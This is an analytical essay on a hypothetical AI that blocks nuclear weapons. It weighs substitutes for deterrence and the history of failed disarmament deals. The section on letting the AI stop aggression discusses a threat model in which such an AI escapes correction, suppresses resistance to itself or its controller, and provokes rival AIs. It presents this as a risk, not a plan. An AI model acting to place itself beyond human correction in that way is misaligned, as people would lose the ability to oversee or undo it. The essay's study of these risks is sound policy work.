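A lottery might deter more than these sums suggest if people find a machine's threat easier to believe than a leader's. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether they do, using an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In their scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO countries if they use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some British respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would launch automatically.

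In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, those who read about the automatic system thought a nuclear strike was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed Putin's line. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide.

The wording may have exaggerated the difference by stating outright that a computer would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and then with 117 members of Parliament. They found some support for the effect in all three experiments but call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". All three were also surveys, so respondents weren't risking their own cities.

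Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that states will use automation to support aggression. The Soviet "dead hand" was meant for retaliation, but a new Russian system could deter NATO from coming to Estonia's aid after a Russian invasion. An AI that let some launches through at random would have a similar drawback, because it would preserve Russia's nuclear threat over Estonia as well as Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons in defense of Lahore.

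The experiments are only a rough guide to how people would react to such an AI. The computer in the imaginary scenario launches by itself, so Putin's willingness to order a launch no longer matters. If an AI only filtered launches, a government would still have to order one, and an invader might doubt that it would.

### Warheads in escrow

A long delay could also prevent some nuclear wars while preserving a threat. Under Turner's "strategic escrow" proposal, the United States and Russia would move warheads to storage sites some distance from their missiles and aircraft. Each would invite observers from the other side, who could only count what went in and out. If a government took warheads out, the observers would raise the alarm, and the weapons would take three or four days to make ready. Turner hoped the other nuclear-armed states would eventually join, until no warhead anywhere was ready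 to fire.

An AI could replace the observers and release warheads to any owner who asked, but only after four days and a public announcement. It would not have to judge the owner's reasons. This would prevent a launch in a moment of panic but not one that a government still wanted four days later.

How well this deters an invasion depends on how long the war lasts. Suppose a war over Lahore is equally likely to end on any given day and lasts two weeks on average, and Pakistan can use its warheads only if the fighting is still going on when they are ready. After a delay of *t* days, the escalation risk is

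0.05 × exp(−*t*/14)

A four-day delay leaves a risk of 3.8 percent, which is enough to deter India. A delay of more than about seven days lowers the risk below 3 percent, and India attacks. India would have a strong reason to plan for a quicker war, especially as Lahore is close to the border. Pakistan could ask for its warheads as soon as Indian troops began to gather, but announcing the request might make India attack sooner.

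Schelling's warning about separating warheads from their missiles applies strongly to escrow. The United States spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Escrow instead gathers warheads in a few places, and inspectors would reveal where those places are. If the missiles, the warhead store and the route between them each have an 80 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all three survive is 51 percent. Submarines would lose much of their advantage because they would have to return to port to collect their warheads.

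Turner was less concerned about surprise attacks, because no attack works perfectly and even a small part of a nuclear force can do terrible damage. This argument is persuasive for thousands of warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, but less so for Pakistan's 170 warheads in a few known buildings. India could attack those buildings with conventional weapons while the time lock was still running.

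The AI would also have to keep the owner's army from seizing the stored warheads. The American planners of 1946 faced the same problem with their international nuclear plants. According to Ford, they accepted that guards could not hold a plant against the country around it. Storing the warheads abroad would keep the owner from seizing them, but the host country could refuse to return them.

### Deterrence without assembled weapons

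States could go further and keep no assembled weapons, relying on nuclear latency, the ability to build them quickly. Ford traces several versions of this idea. Michael Mazarr's 1997 "virtual nuclear arsenals" would consist of missiles, warheads and other parts that a state could reassemble into a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Jonathan Schell's "weaponless deterrence" would abolish the weapons but leave states with the knowledge to make them and a defined level of readiness to do so. In either case, an AI could guard the parts or materials and release them under agreed conditions.

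Latency offers little protection against a fast invasion. In the example above, a delay of four weeks would reduce the escalation risk to 0.7 percent, and the invader might capture the factories before they had produced anything. Latency works better for countries that can hold out for months behind an ocean or a strong army, although those countries need it least.

Supporters of virtual arsenals have mostly wanted them to deter rearmament, not invasion. Acton (2016) examines when states would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so first. When that incentive is strong, states race to rebuild, as Schelling feared. Harald Müller, whom Ford cites, objects that virtual arsenals would also preserve institutions with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons possible. Someone who wanted to keep deterring invasions might see that as an advantage.

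Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, gives three conditions under which nuclear latency is most likely to deter. A country must be able to make fissile material, it must convince others that it isn't already set on building a bomb, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are particularly well placed. An AI that guarded the material would make it easier for a country to convince others that it isn't set on building a bomb. But the threat would be credible only if an invader also believed the AI would release the material in time.

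A country's latent ability to build nuclear weapons may influence its allies more than its enemies. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan's leaders. Ford suggests that the possibility of a Japanese bomb makes the United States especially eager to stress its guarantees. With nuclear weapons blocked, those guarantees would help Japan only if the United States could defend it with conventional forces.

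India and Pakistan are one of the closest real examples of virtual arsenals. In 1993, the CIA's director, James Woolsey, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that he saw little difference between this and having them already assembled. The two countries did not fight a war between then and their nuclear tests in 1998, a year before the Kargil war. But a few years of peace are weak evidence, since they had also avoided a full-scale war for most of the previous two decades. Each country also controlled its own weapon parts, so it didn't have to wonder whether an AI would hand them over.

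## What could restrain war in place of the nuclear threat

If an AI blocks every nuclear launch, something else has to deter an Indian government from invading Lahore. Pakistan could build an army able to repel an invasion, threaten some other severe punishment, or find allies willing to fight. The AI could also stop the invasion, but that would go far beyond blocking nuclear weapons.

### Making an invasion fail

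*Conventional Deterrence* (Mearsheimer 2018) defines its subject as persuading an adversary not to start a war because the expected losses and risks outweigh the benefits. In the earlier calculation, India had a 60 percent chance of winning something worth 100 and would lose 30 in the fighting, so with no nuclear risk an attack was worth +30. Pakistan could reduce that value to zero by cutting India's chance of winning to 30 percent, or by making the war so long that India would lose 60, even if its chance of winning stayed at 60 percent.

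Mearsheimer's theory depends mostly on how long the attacker expects the war to last. *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), a later talk by Mearsheimer, describes three strategies. In a blitzkrieg, the attacker seeks a quick, decisive victory, like Germany's over France in 1940. In a war of attrition, the attacker also seeks a decisive victory, but expects it to be slow and to bring heavy losses. With a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes some territory and then defends it. Deterrence fails when a government believes a blitzkrieg will work, and usually holds when it expects a war of attrition. For example, Hitler wanted to attack France soon after Poland fell in 1939, but his generals doubted they could win and at first prevented the attack.

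Pakistan could deter India by convincing it that a war would be long, even if Pakistan could not win. This would be difficult at Lahore, which is only about 25 kilometres from the border.

Some governments attack even without a plan for quick victory. Mearsheimer's main examples are Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973, whose leaders felt they could not live with the existing situation. Egypt crossed the Suez Canal, seized a strip of the Sinai and went on the defensive, hoping to make Israel negotiate over the rest. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then, so nuclear deterrence didn't prevent this attack either. Conventional deterrence is also very difficult when the attacker is far stronger, as Germany was when it invaded Poland.

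Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could fit the theory in two ways. In the usual Western account, President Putin expected a blitzkrieg to succeed. Mearsheimer thinks Putin had limited aims and mainly wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO. He points out that Russia sent at most 190,000 troops, whereas Germany used 1.5 million to conquer half of Poland, and that Russia proposed negotiations a day after invading. The size of the force is good evidence that Russia could not have conquered all of Ukraine, but not that Putin knew this. The early advance on Kyiv looks more like an attempt to bring down the government quickly than a campaign with limited aims.

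If Putin invaded because he expected an easy victory, a Ukrainian army that looked as strong as it turned out to be might have deterred him, but it might not have if he felt he had no choice. A country that lost its nuclear deterrent would therefore need its army to be strong and look strong, and even experts find armies hard to judge. For example, *Mearsheimer's folly* argues that Mearsheimer's bold statements about NATO's capability in the Cold War were clearly wrong, and that people could have seen this at the time.

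### How much cheaper defence is than attack

Whether Pakistan could afford such an army depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as a ratio:

cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory / cost of the forces the defender has deployed

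If Pakistan spends $10 billion on defending its border and India would need a $30 billion force to break through, the ratio is 3. India spends roughly eight times as much on its armed forces as Pakistan does. If India could use half of that against Pakistan and kept the rest for China and other purposes, Pakistan would need a ratio above 4 to be safe.

By a common rule of thumb, a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength. Møller (1996), in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence*, warns that the rule applies to single engagements, not to whole wars or surprise attacks. An attacker with only twice the defender's forces overall may have six times as many where it attacks.

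Some scholars think nobody can measure the ratio, and prefer to count the casualties an attacker suffers for each piece of territory it takes. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics exaggerate the difficulty. But even a moderate error could be fatal for a government that relies on the ratio for its survival. If Pakistan built its army for a ratio of 5 and the true figure was 3, it would discover the error only when India attacked.

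### Armies that can defend but not attack

Pakistan could also try to reassure India, which might otherwise attack before Pakistan's new army was ready. Peace researchers in Europe developed the idea of non-offensive defence, in which a country organizes its forces to repel an invasion but not to launch one. Møller says that one of its main purposes has always been to make nuclear weapons unnecessary. If *D* is a country's defensive strength and *O* is its offensive strength, both countries are secure when

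*D*(Pakistan) > *O*(India) and *D*(India) > *O*(Pakistan)

Møller uses the term "mutual defensive superiority" for a situation in which each country's defence is stronger than the other's attack. Suppose Pakistan can stop an attacking force of 150 and India can attack with 200. If India converted a third of its attacking force into units that could fight only on Indian soil, it could attack with only about 133, and both countries would be safe. But India would be giving up its ability to invade just after a block on nuclear weapons had made that ability more useful.

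*Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture* (Conetta 1995) describes a design called the "spider in its web". The web is a countrywide network of sensors, supplies and light units that slows an invader. The spiders are a smaller number of armoured units that destroy the invader or drive it out. They depend on the web for cover and support, so they lose most of their strength if they cross the border. Møller adds that small, scattered units leave an enemy few good targets for a surprise attack, and that a country saves money by not buying equipment for long-range offensives.

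Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that the offence-defence balance affects whether a hostile state decides to attack but is a poor guide to whether a state is hostile. An aggressor could adopt a defensive posture to deceive its neighbours. If Blagden is right, non-offensive defence could still protect Pakistan by making an invasion difficult, but it would do less to end the suspicion between Pakistan and India.

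Security is harder to achieve among several rivals than between two. Conetta points out that if each rival tries to be as strong as all the others combined, the arms race has no natural end. A strong advantage for defence could provide one. Among three equally strong countries, each can be safe from the other two combined if attackers need more than twice the defender's forces. Among nine, the ratio would have to be more than eight to one.

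Very weak countries can't reliably defend themselves alone. Conetta writes that no amount of defensive restructuring would give Estonia a robust defence against a determined Russian invasion.

### What drones have changed

Drones have made large advances difficult in Ukraine, which is encouraging for a country in Pakistan's position. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small. Drone units make up 20 percent of its military personnel and cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. Other drones strike supply depots, command posts and reserves 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, which previously required aircraft or expensive missiles. He warns other countries against preparing for a kind of war that is no longer decisive.

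If India expected that kind of war, it would have less reason to start one. Taiwan hopes to deter China in a similar way. Cogan and Panda find in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses and complicating its supply lines. But they say the advantage depends on buying drones cheaply, keeping factories running and adapting military doctrine.

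The balance may also change again. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) doubts that aerial drones will dominate in the long term, because counter-drone measures are developing rapidly. Defense One (2026) reports that Ukraine is starting to widely use attacks that combine flying and ground robots. If robots can lead an assault through ground too deadly for infantry, attackers may recover some of what they have lost, and a country with a much better AI might do so suddenly.

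Mass production could help the defender in the long run. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's (2019) simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. For example, if a defender has too few troops to cover its border, an invader with a slightly larger force can exploit more of the gaps. Those gaps close once the defender has enough drones to watch every road.

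Drones can also help an invader hold land it has taken. India might seize a strip of land along the border overnight, then use its own drones to stop Pakistan from retaking it. A strong advantage for defence therefore makes a country harder to conquer but may make a small, quick land grab more attractive. Mearsheimer thinks such limited attacks usually turn into wars of attrition. That risk should discourage governments from trying them, but a government may not expect it.

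Even a successful defence can be terrible for the defender. Ukraine has prevented Russia from conquering it, but the war has now lasted longer than the First World War.

### Other ways to punish an attacker

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) looked for weapons that could partly replace nuclear ones as a deterrent. The aim was to reduce the world's nuclear arsenals to about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons in total, few enough to make a catastrophic nuclear winter very unlikely, without leaving the nuclear-armed states feeling defenceless. A suitable weapon would have to threaten something the enemy valued, survive a first strike, and not risk a global catastrophe. The enemy would also have to know about it but be unable to defend against it.

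If an AI blocked all nuclear weapons, none of Baum's three most promising candidates would be a good replacement. The AI would stop neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, and high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would damage electrical equipment. The third candidate was non-contagious biological weapons, but Baum lost confidence in them after experts on such weapons objected, and Baum's *Debate Page* calls them "not so promising after all".

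An international treaty bans biological weapons, and many critics objected to Baum's idea on moral grounds. Koblentz (2015), in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, sets those objections aside and argues that the weapons would not deter reliably. Their effects are slow and hard to predict, and a prepared country can limit the harm with protective equipment and medicine. To make a threat believable, a government would have to reveal what it had. That would help the enemy prepare, whereas displaying nuclear missiles does not make them easier to stop.

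Conventional missiles and drones are the more obvious choice, but they destroy slowly. The Hiroshima bomb had the explosive force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. A long-range attack drone of the kind Russia uses against Ukraine carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms, so matching the bomb would take 300,000 of them. Zagorodnyuk says Russia has recently launched almost 1,000 in a night, and at that rate launching 300,000 would take about 300 nights. Accurate drones can do more damage per ton by hitting power stations and refineries, but the victim has time to repair them, shoot back or negotiate.

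That delay makes the threat less frightening. Mearsheimer says civilians may suffer greatly in conventional wars, but rarely immediately, and he sees little evidence that fear of civilian casualties affects decisions to start them. Baum cites a concern that conventional deterrence could lead to smaller but more frequent conflicts, because the harm is gradual. Missiles would be more useful to Pakistan for destroying the bridges and fuel depots that an invading army needs, as part of an ordinary defence.

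Cyberattacks on banks or power grids have the same weakness that Koblentz finds in biological weapons. If Pakistan told India which networks it could disable, India would secure them, but India might not believe a threat that left out those details. Attacks on military networks could also encourage a first strike. Mearsheimer says he does not know whether the side that attacks first would paralyze the other's army or whether the victim could still do the same in return.

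### If states turn to these weapons anyway

A government that had just lost its nuclear deterrent might not wait for a good substitute. Koblentz calls the "poor man's atomic bomb" a myth, but a frightened government could believe it. It might also start a secret weapons programme as insurance, intending to reveal it only in an emergency. An accident, a theft or a desperate order could then cause a disaster.

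Contagious biological weapons would pose the greatest danger. Baum rejected them from the start because they could cause a global catastrophe comparable to nuclear winter. They could also harm the country that released them, so most governments have a strong reason to avoid them. But a government facing conquest might accept that risk, especially with no nuclear retaliation to fear.

In the illustrative figures used earlier, a perfect block removes a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. If it also adds a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a biological war that kills as many, expected deaths do not fall, even before counting any extra conventional wars. Nobody has good evidence on how likely governments would be to turn to biological weapons. The builder would therefore need to strengthen biological weapons monitoring before switching on the block, and to give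 weak states some safer means of defence.

### Promises to fight for one another

Members of a collective security system each promise to help defend any other member that is attacked. This could protect even Estonia, if an invader believed the promise. Suppose outside help would cut India's chance of taking Lahore from 60 to 10 percent. With the earlier figures, India would attack unless it thought help was at least 60 percent likely.

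The League of Nations, founded in 1920, had some success with small countries. In 1925, it got Greece to withdraw from Bulgaria soon after Greece invaded. It failed against stronger countries. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. The League took more than a year to condemn the seizure, and Japan then announced that it was leaving the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed economic sanctions but left out oil, partly because Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. Italy conquered Ethiopia in seven months.

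The UN Charter gives the Security Council the power to authorize war against an aggressor, but any of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto a decision. The council backed the defence of South Korea in 1950 while the Soviet Union, which would have vetoed the decision, was boycotting its meetings. In 1990, it authorized the American-led coalition that later drove Iraq out of Kuwait. That war showed that collective security can reverse an invasion, though it had not deterred Iraq from invading. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

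If an AI blocked nuclear weapons, other countries might be more likely to help a country under attack, since helping would no longer risk nuclear war. But the UN Security Council veto would remain, and countries would still be tempted to leave the fighting to others. Suppose ten countries would each gain 5 from stopping an invasion, and stopping it would cost 30. Together they would gain 50, but none would have reason to act alone, because it would spend 30 to gain 5.

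Countries close to a war may also disagree about whom to help. Conetta saw this in the European response to the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and concluded that collective security works better on a global scale, with more political distance from each conflict. A permanent international force that could help any country under attack would be ideal, but Conetta considers it the least practicable option, noting that by some measures it would need several hundred thousand troops and a support base at least 40 percent as large. A more modest option is to lend a threatened country light defensive units that fit into its own defensive web. Stationing such units in Estonia in advance would make help much easier to believe in than written assurances like those Ukraine received, which Russia broke.

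A group of academics and peace campaigners has drafted a Universal Global Peace Treaty, partly in anticipation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Countries that joined would promise not to wage war on one another, including with AI, and would refer violations to the United Nations. They could also sign an optional protocol committing them to seek negotiated ends to their civil wars. The draft's supporters suggest that the treaty take effect once 40 countries have ratified it. They hope it would reduce the fear that might lead a country to attack a rival's AI project, and that a future superintelligence would treat it as evidence that people want peace.

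The UN Charter has banned most wars between states since 1945, so the treaty would mainly repeat an existing promise and rely on the same Security Council to enforce it. Forty countries could bring it into force even if none of them had nuclear weapons. Supporters can reasonably answer that governments care about their reputations, as the United States and Britain did when they joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Concern for its reputation might make a government hesitate over a war it did not badly want, but it probably wouldn't save Lahore. The treaty's effect on a superintelligence is even less certain, because one indifferent to human wishes would have no reason to care about it.

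### Letting the AI stop aggression

An AI that could disable nine nuclear arsenals might also be able to stop an invading army. If its designers told it to prevent aggression as well as nuclear use, Pakistan, for example, would not need a stronger army or reliable allies. But the AI would have to decide what counts as aggression, which is much harder than recognizing a nuclear explosion.

The 1971 war between India and Pakistan shows how hard it would be for an AI with orders to stop aggression to decide what to block. Pakistan's army was killing large numbers of civilians in East Pakistan, and millions of refugees had fled to India. India armed and trained guerrillas to fight the Pakistani army. In December, Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and India then invaded East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh. The AI could have blocked the guerrillas' weapons, the Pakistani air strikes or the Indian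 invasion. If it had blocked only the invasion, the killing of civilians might have continued.

Disputed borders would cause similar trouble. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, so each can describe an advance there as recovering its own land. China regards Taiwan as part of China and would call an attempt to take it an internal matter. Attacks by proxies would be even harder to judge. To decide whether India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 were self-defence, an AI would have had to know who ordered the insurgent attack that preceded them.

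Governments have never agreed on a rule that settles such cases automatically. The definition of aggression that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974 treats the first use of force as evidence of aggression and covers some attacks by armed bands, but it lets the Security Council decide otherwise based on the circumstances. The AI would make that political judgment instead, and no state could veto its decision.

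The role of an AI that stopped invasions would also tend to grow. If it didn't stop civil wars too, governments would fight through rebels. If it cut off the rebels' weapons, it would need to inspect cargo and watch borders, and it would be protecting dictators from their own people. In April 2025, India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. An AI that prevented Pakistan from fighting over the water would have to settle the dispute some other way or leave Pakistan to accept the loss. After enough of these decisions, the AI would control the use of force everywhere and rule on the disputes behind it, which is much of what a government does.

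There is a serious case for accepting this. People in Lahore don't need an army to protect them from Karachi, because both cities are under one government. A world authority could give Estonia the same security against Russia, regardless of Estonia's wealth or alliances. On the earlier illustrative figures, an AI that prevented both nuclear and great-power conventional war would save an average of 3.1 million lives a year. It would also prevent any extra conventional wars that a nuclear block might cause.

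A simpler rule might capture part of the benefit. The AI could stop any large armed force from crossing the lines that separate countries' forces on the day the rule takes effect, without asking who was right. This would protect both Lahore and Delhi from invasion. But it would also make past conquests permanent, including Russia's in Ukraine if that war had not been settled, and forbid interventions such as Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979. Without further rules, it would not prevent bombing, blockades or proxy wars.

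The case against such an authority is that nobody could correct it if it went wrong. People can vote out a bad government, overthrow it or move to another country, and foreign armies have sometimes defeated the worst ones. An AI that could stop every army could also stop all resistance to itself or to whoever controlled it. If losing control of it would kill a billion people, a 0.31 percent chance of that each year would cancel out the 3.1 million lives saved. A permanent dictatorship might kill far fewer people and still be worse than many wars.

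Other countries would probably try to escape a peacekeeping AI's control. Conetta observes that a state with global military power provokes others to counterbalance it even when it acts only as an arbitrator. The AI's rivals would have reason to build their own AIs, and it could keep the peace reliably only by stopping them. It would then be regulating computing and research as well as armies. An AI limited to nuclear weapons would face some of the same resistance, but it would have fewer decisions to make and less reason to interfere in ordinary politics.

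### Choosing among them

| Replacement | Speed of introduction | Protection for weak states | Power concentrated in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional defence | Years, though drones are quicker to build than tanks | Possibly good for Pakistan, poor for Estonia alone | No more than the block needs |
| Other severe retaliation | Months to years | Unreliable, and biological threats endanger everyone | No more than the block needs |
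| Collective security | A treaty could be quick, but forces in place take longer | Good only if others would really fight | No more than the block needs |
| An AI that stops aggression | Quick once the AI is capable enough | Very good if it judges fairly and stays under control | Extreme |

Conventional defence and collective security work best together. Conetta proposes that countries restructure their armies for defence, promise to help one another, and support a small international force for cases these measures don't cover. The stronger each country's own defence is, the fewer foreign troops it needs, and the less its allies risk by sending them. This combination also leaves decisions about war with people.

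Relying on allied troops would suit some countries better than others. Estonia already has allies, and they could station more troops there before an AI made nuclear weapons unusable. Pakistan has a larger army than Estonia but fewer countries likely to fight India on its behalf. China is the obvious candidate, but a Chinese promise to defend Lahore could turn a war between India and Pakistan into a great-power war.

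## Would nuclear-armed states accept it?

In deciding whether to let an AI block its nuclear weapons, each of the nine nuclear-armed states would have to weigh safety from nuclear attack against what it would lose. The losses would differ between states, mostly according to whose army they fear.

### What each state would lose

| State | Main adversary | Conventional position | What it would lose |
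|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | NATO | Stronger than most neighbours, weaker than NATO as a whole | Its answer to NATO's stronger forces, and the threat that helps keep NATO troops out of Ukraine |
| United States | Russia and China | Strongest overall, with an ocean on each side | The nuclear part of its promises to allies |
| China | United States | Strong near its own coast, weaker far from it | Little under its declared policy, but some insurance against a disastrous defeat |
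| France | Russia | Far from the Russian army, with allies in between | A deterrent that doesn't depend on the United States |
| United Kingdom | Russia | An island with strong allies | Much the same as France |
| India | China and Pakistan | Stronger than Pakistan, weaker than China | Its counterweight to China |
| Pakistan | India | Weaker than India | Its counterweight to India |
| Israel | Iran | Stronger than its neighbours, but very small | A last resort if its army failed |
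| North Korea | United States and South Korea | A large army with old equipment | Its best protection against an invasion that would end its government |

A block would give India more freedom to attack Pakistan, but India also has a disputed border with China, which defeated it in a war there in 1962. With nuclear weapons blocked, India would probably move more of its army to the Himalayas, which would leave fewer divisions to attack Lahore. An Indian government might even refuse the block for fear of China.

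The United States looks likely to gain the most, since nuclear weapons are the only ones that could destroy it quickly. Other governments can see this and would be suspicious of any block on nuclear weapons that Washington proposed. Many leading AI companies are also American, which could add to the suspicion.

Governments have reasons besides deterrence to keep nuclear weapons. The weapons set Britain and France apart from other European countries of similar size, and every nuclear-armed state has officers, laboratories and shipyards whose work depends on them.

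American allies without nuclear weapons, such as Estonia and Japan, could urge the United States to refuse, and would probably want more American troops on their soil before agreeing. Most other countries have no nuclear protector. They would lose nothing directly and would escape the famine that a distant nuclear war might cause. More than 70 countries have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons, so a block would have plenty of support, though mostly from governments with little influence over the nine nuclear-armed states.

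### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946, when no other country had nuclear weapons, the United States offered to give up its own. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

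Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps in the American plan as a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan partway and kept their bombs and the information. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

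After the Second World War, the United States also had a reason similar to Pakistan's for keeping its nuclear weapons. It was sending its wartime army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

An AI could solve part of this problem by blocking every country's weapons at the same moment. But before the block took effect, states might still have to reveal where their warheads were, and a rival could use that information for a disarming strike if the project collapsed.

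Inspection was another obstacle. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Soviet leaders worried about appearing to reject inspection. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. Stalin soon approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

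Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real punishment was war, and a veto at the UN could not prevent one. A veto over a nuclear-blocking AI would matter much more, because a country that gave it up could lose the use of its weapons without anyone having to fight.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

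A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had lost hope by mid-1946 and were negotiating for propaganda.

Baruch identified the problem that a block would raise for Pakistan. He told the commission that before a country would give up "any winning weapons", it needed a guarantee of safety against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. His plan contained no such guarantee.

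### Reagan's offer to share

Forty years later, the two superpowers came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons when Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. Reagan was determined to develop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviets feared, among other things, that the United States would strike first and use the shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived.

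Reagan proposed to eliminate ballistic missiles and share the missile shield. Gorbachev did not believe him. According to the American record of their second session, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. He said that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

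Gorbachev's last point would apply even more strongly to an AI. A president could sincerely promise to share a nuclear-blocking AI without understanding what its engineers had built. Reagan also would have left office before he could keep his promise. His term ended in January 1989, and under the terms discussed at Reykjavik, neither country could deploy a shield until about 1996.

The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Reagan tried a different argument the next morning. He said the United States would share its research under a binding treaty and out of self-interest, because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. This is a better argument than an appeal to trust, but it applies only after the technology has been shared. Until then, the country with the shield could gain a great deal by keeping it to itself.

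Reagan also compared the shield to a gas mask. Countries had outlawed poison gas after the First World War, but people kept their masks in case it came back. He expected that if the two superpowers began to disarm and stood together, hardly any other nuclear-armed country would refuse to follow, but judging by the table of interests, several might.

In the final session, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it," according to the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986). But the agreement depended on SDI. Gorbachev wanted all testing confined to laboratories for the next ten years, and Reagan refused.

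Gorbachev and Reagan were both thinking about how the deal would look at home. In the Soviet record, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev says Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test a shield in space while both sides were destroying their missiles. Reagan says his critics would accuse him of capitulating if he accepted the word "laboratory". Earlier that afternoon, Gorbachev warned that an agreement with a winner and a loser would not last, because the loser would try to undermine it. Pakistan would have the same incentive to undermine an AI's block on nuclear weapons if the block left it exposed to India.

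Some Americans worried about what would restrain the Soviet army if nuclear weapons disappeared. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, a member of the delegation recalls that Reagan wanted to keep nuclear cruise missiles until the two sides' conventional forces were better balanced. Reagan supposedly told Gorbachev that he did not want "to make the world safe for conventional warfare."

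The memoir may not be reliable on this point. It says Reagan never agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 1996, but in the Soviet transcript he suggests doing so. Still, the concern was real. In the American record of the second session, Reagan says the two countries would need to tackle conventional weapons too. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was alarmed enough to visit Reagan the next month, and they issued a statement reaffirming NATO's need for nuclear deterrence.

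Reagan and Gorbachev were also much more willing to abolish nuclear weapons than their own governments were. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018) reports that Reagan's most influential advisers opposed abolition. Soviet military leaders had drafted a disarmament plan as propaganda, expecting the United States to reject it, and Gorbachev then used it as a serious proposal. An analyst who considered only national interests would not have predicted how far the two leaders were willing to go. But even they could not agree while only one side might end up with a working shield.

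### What happened to countries that disarmed

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but told the public about the bombs only in 1993. It disarmed when its borders were becoming safer, so nobody had to offer it a security guarantee. Its white government may also have preferred not to leave the bombs to its successors. None of today's nine nuclear-armed states is in quite that position, though Britain faces less danger of invasion than most of them.

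Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine, and when Russia later broke its promises, it could veto any action by the council.

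Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. In 2011 rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Libya had never been close to having a bomb, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. But North Korea's government said publicly that the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

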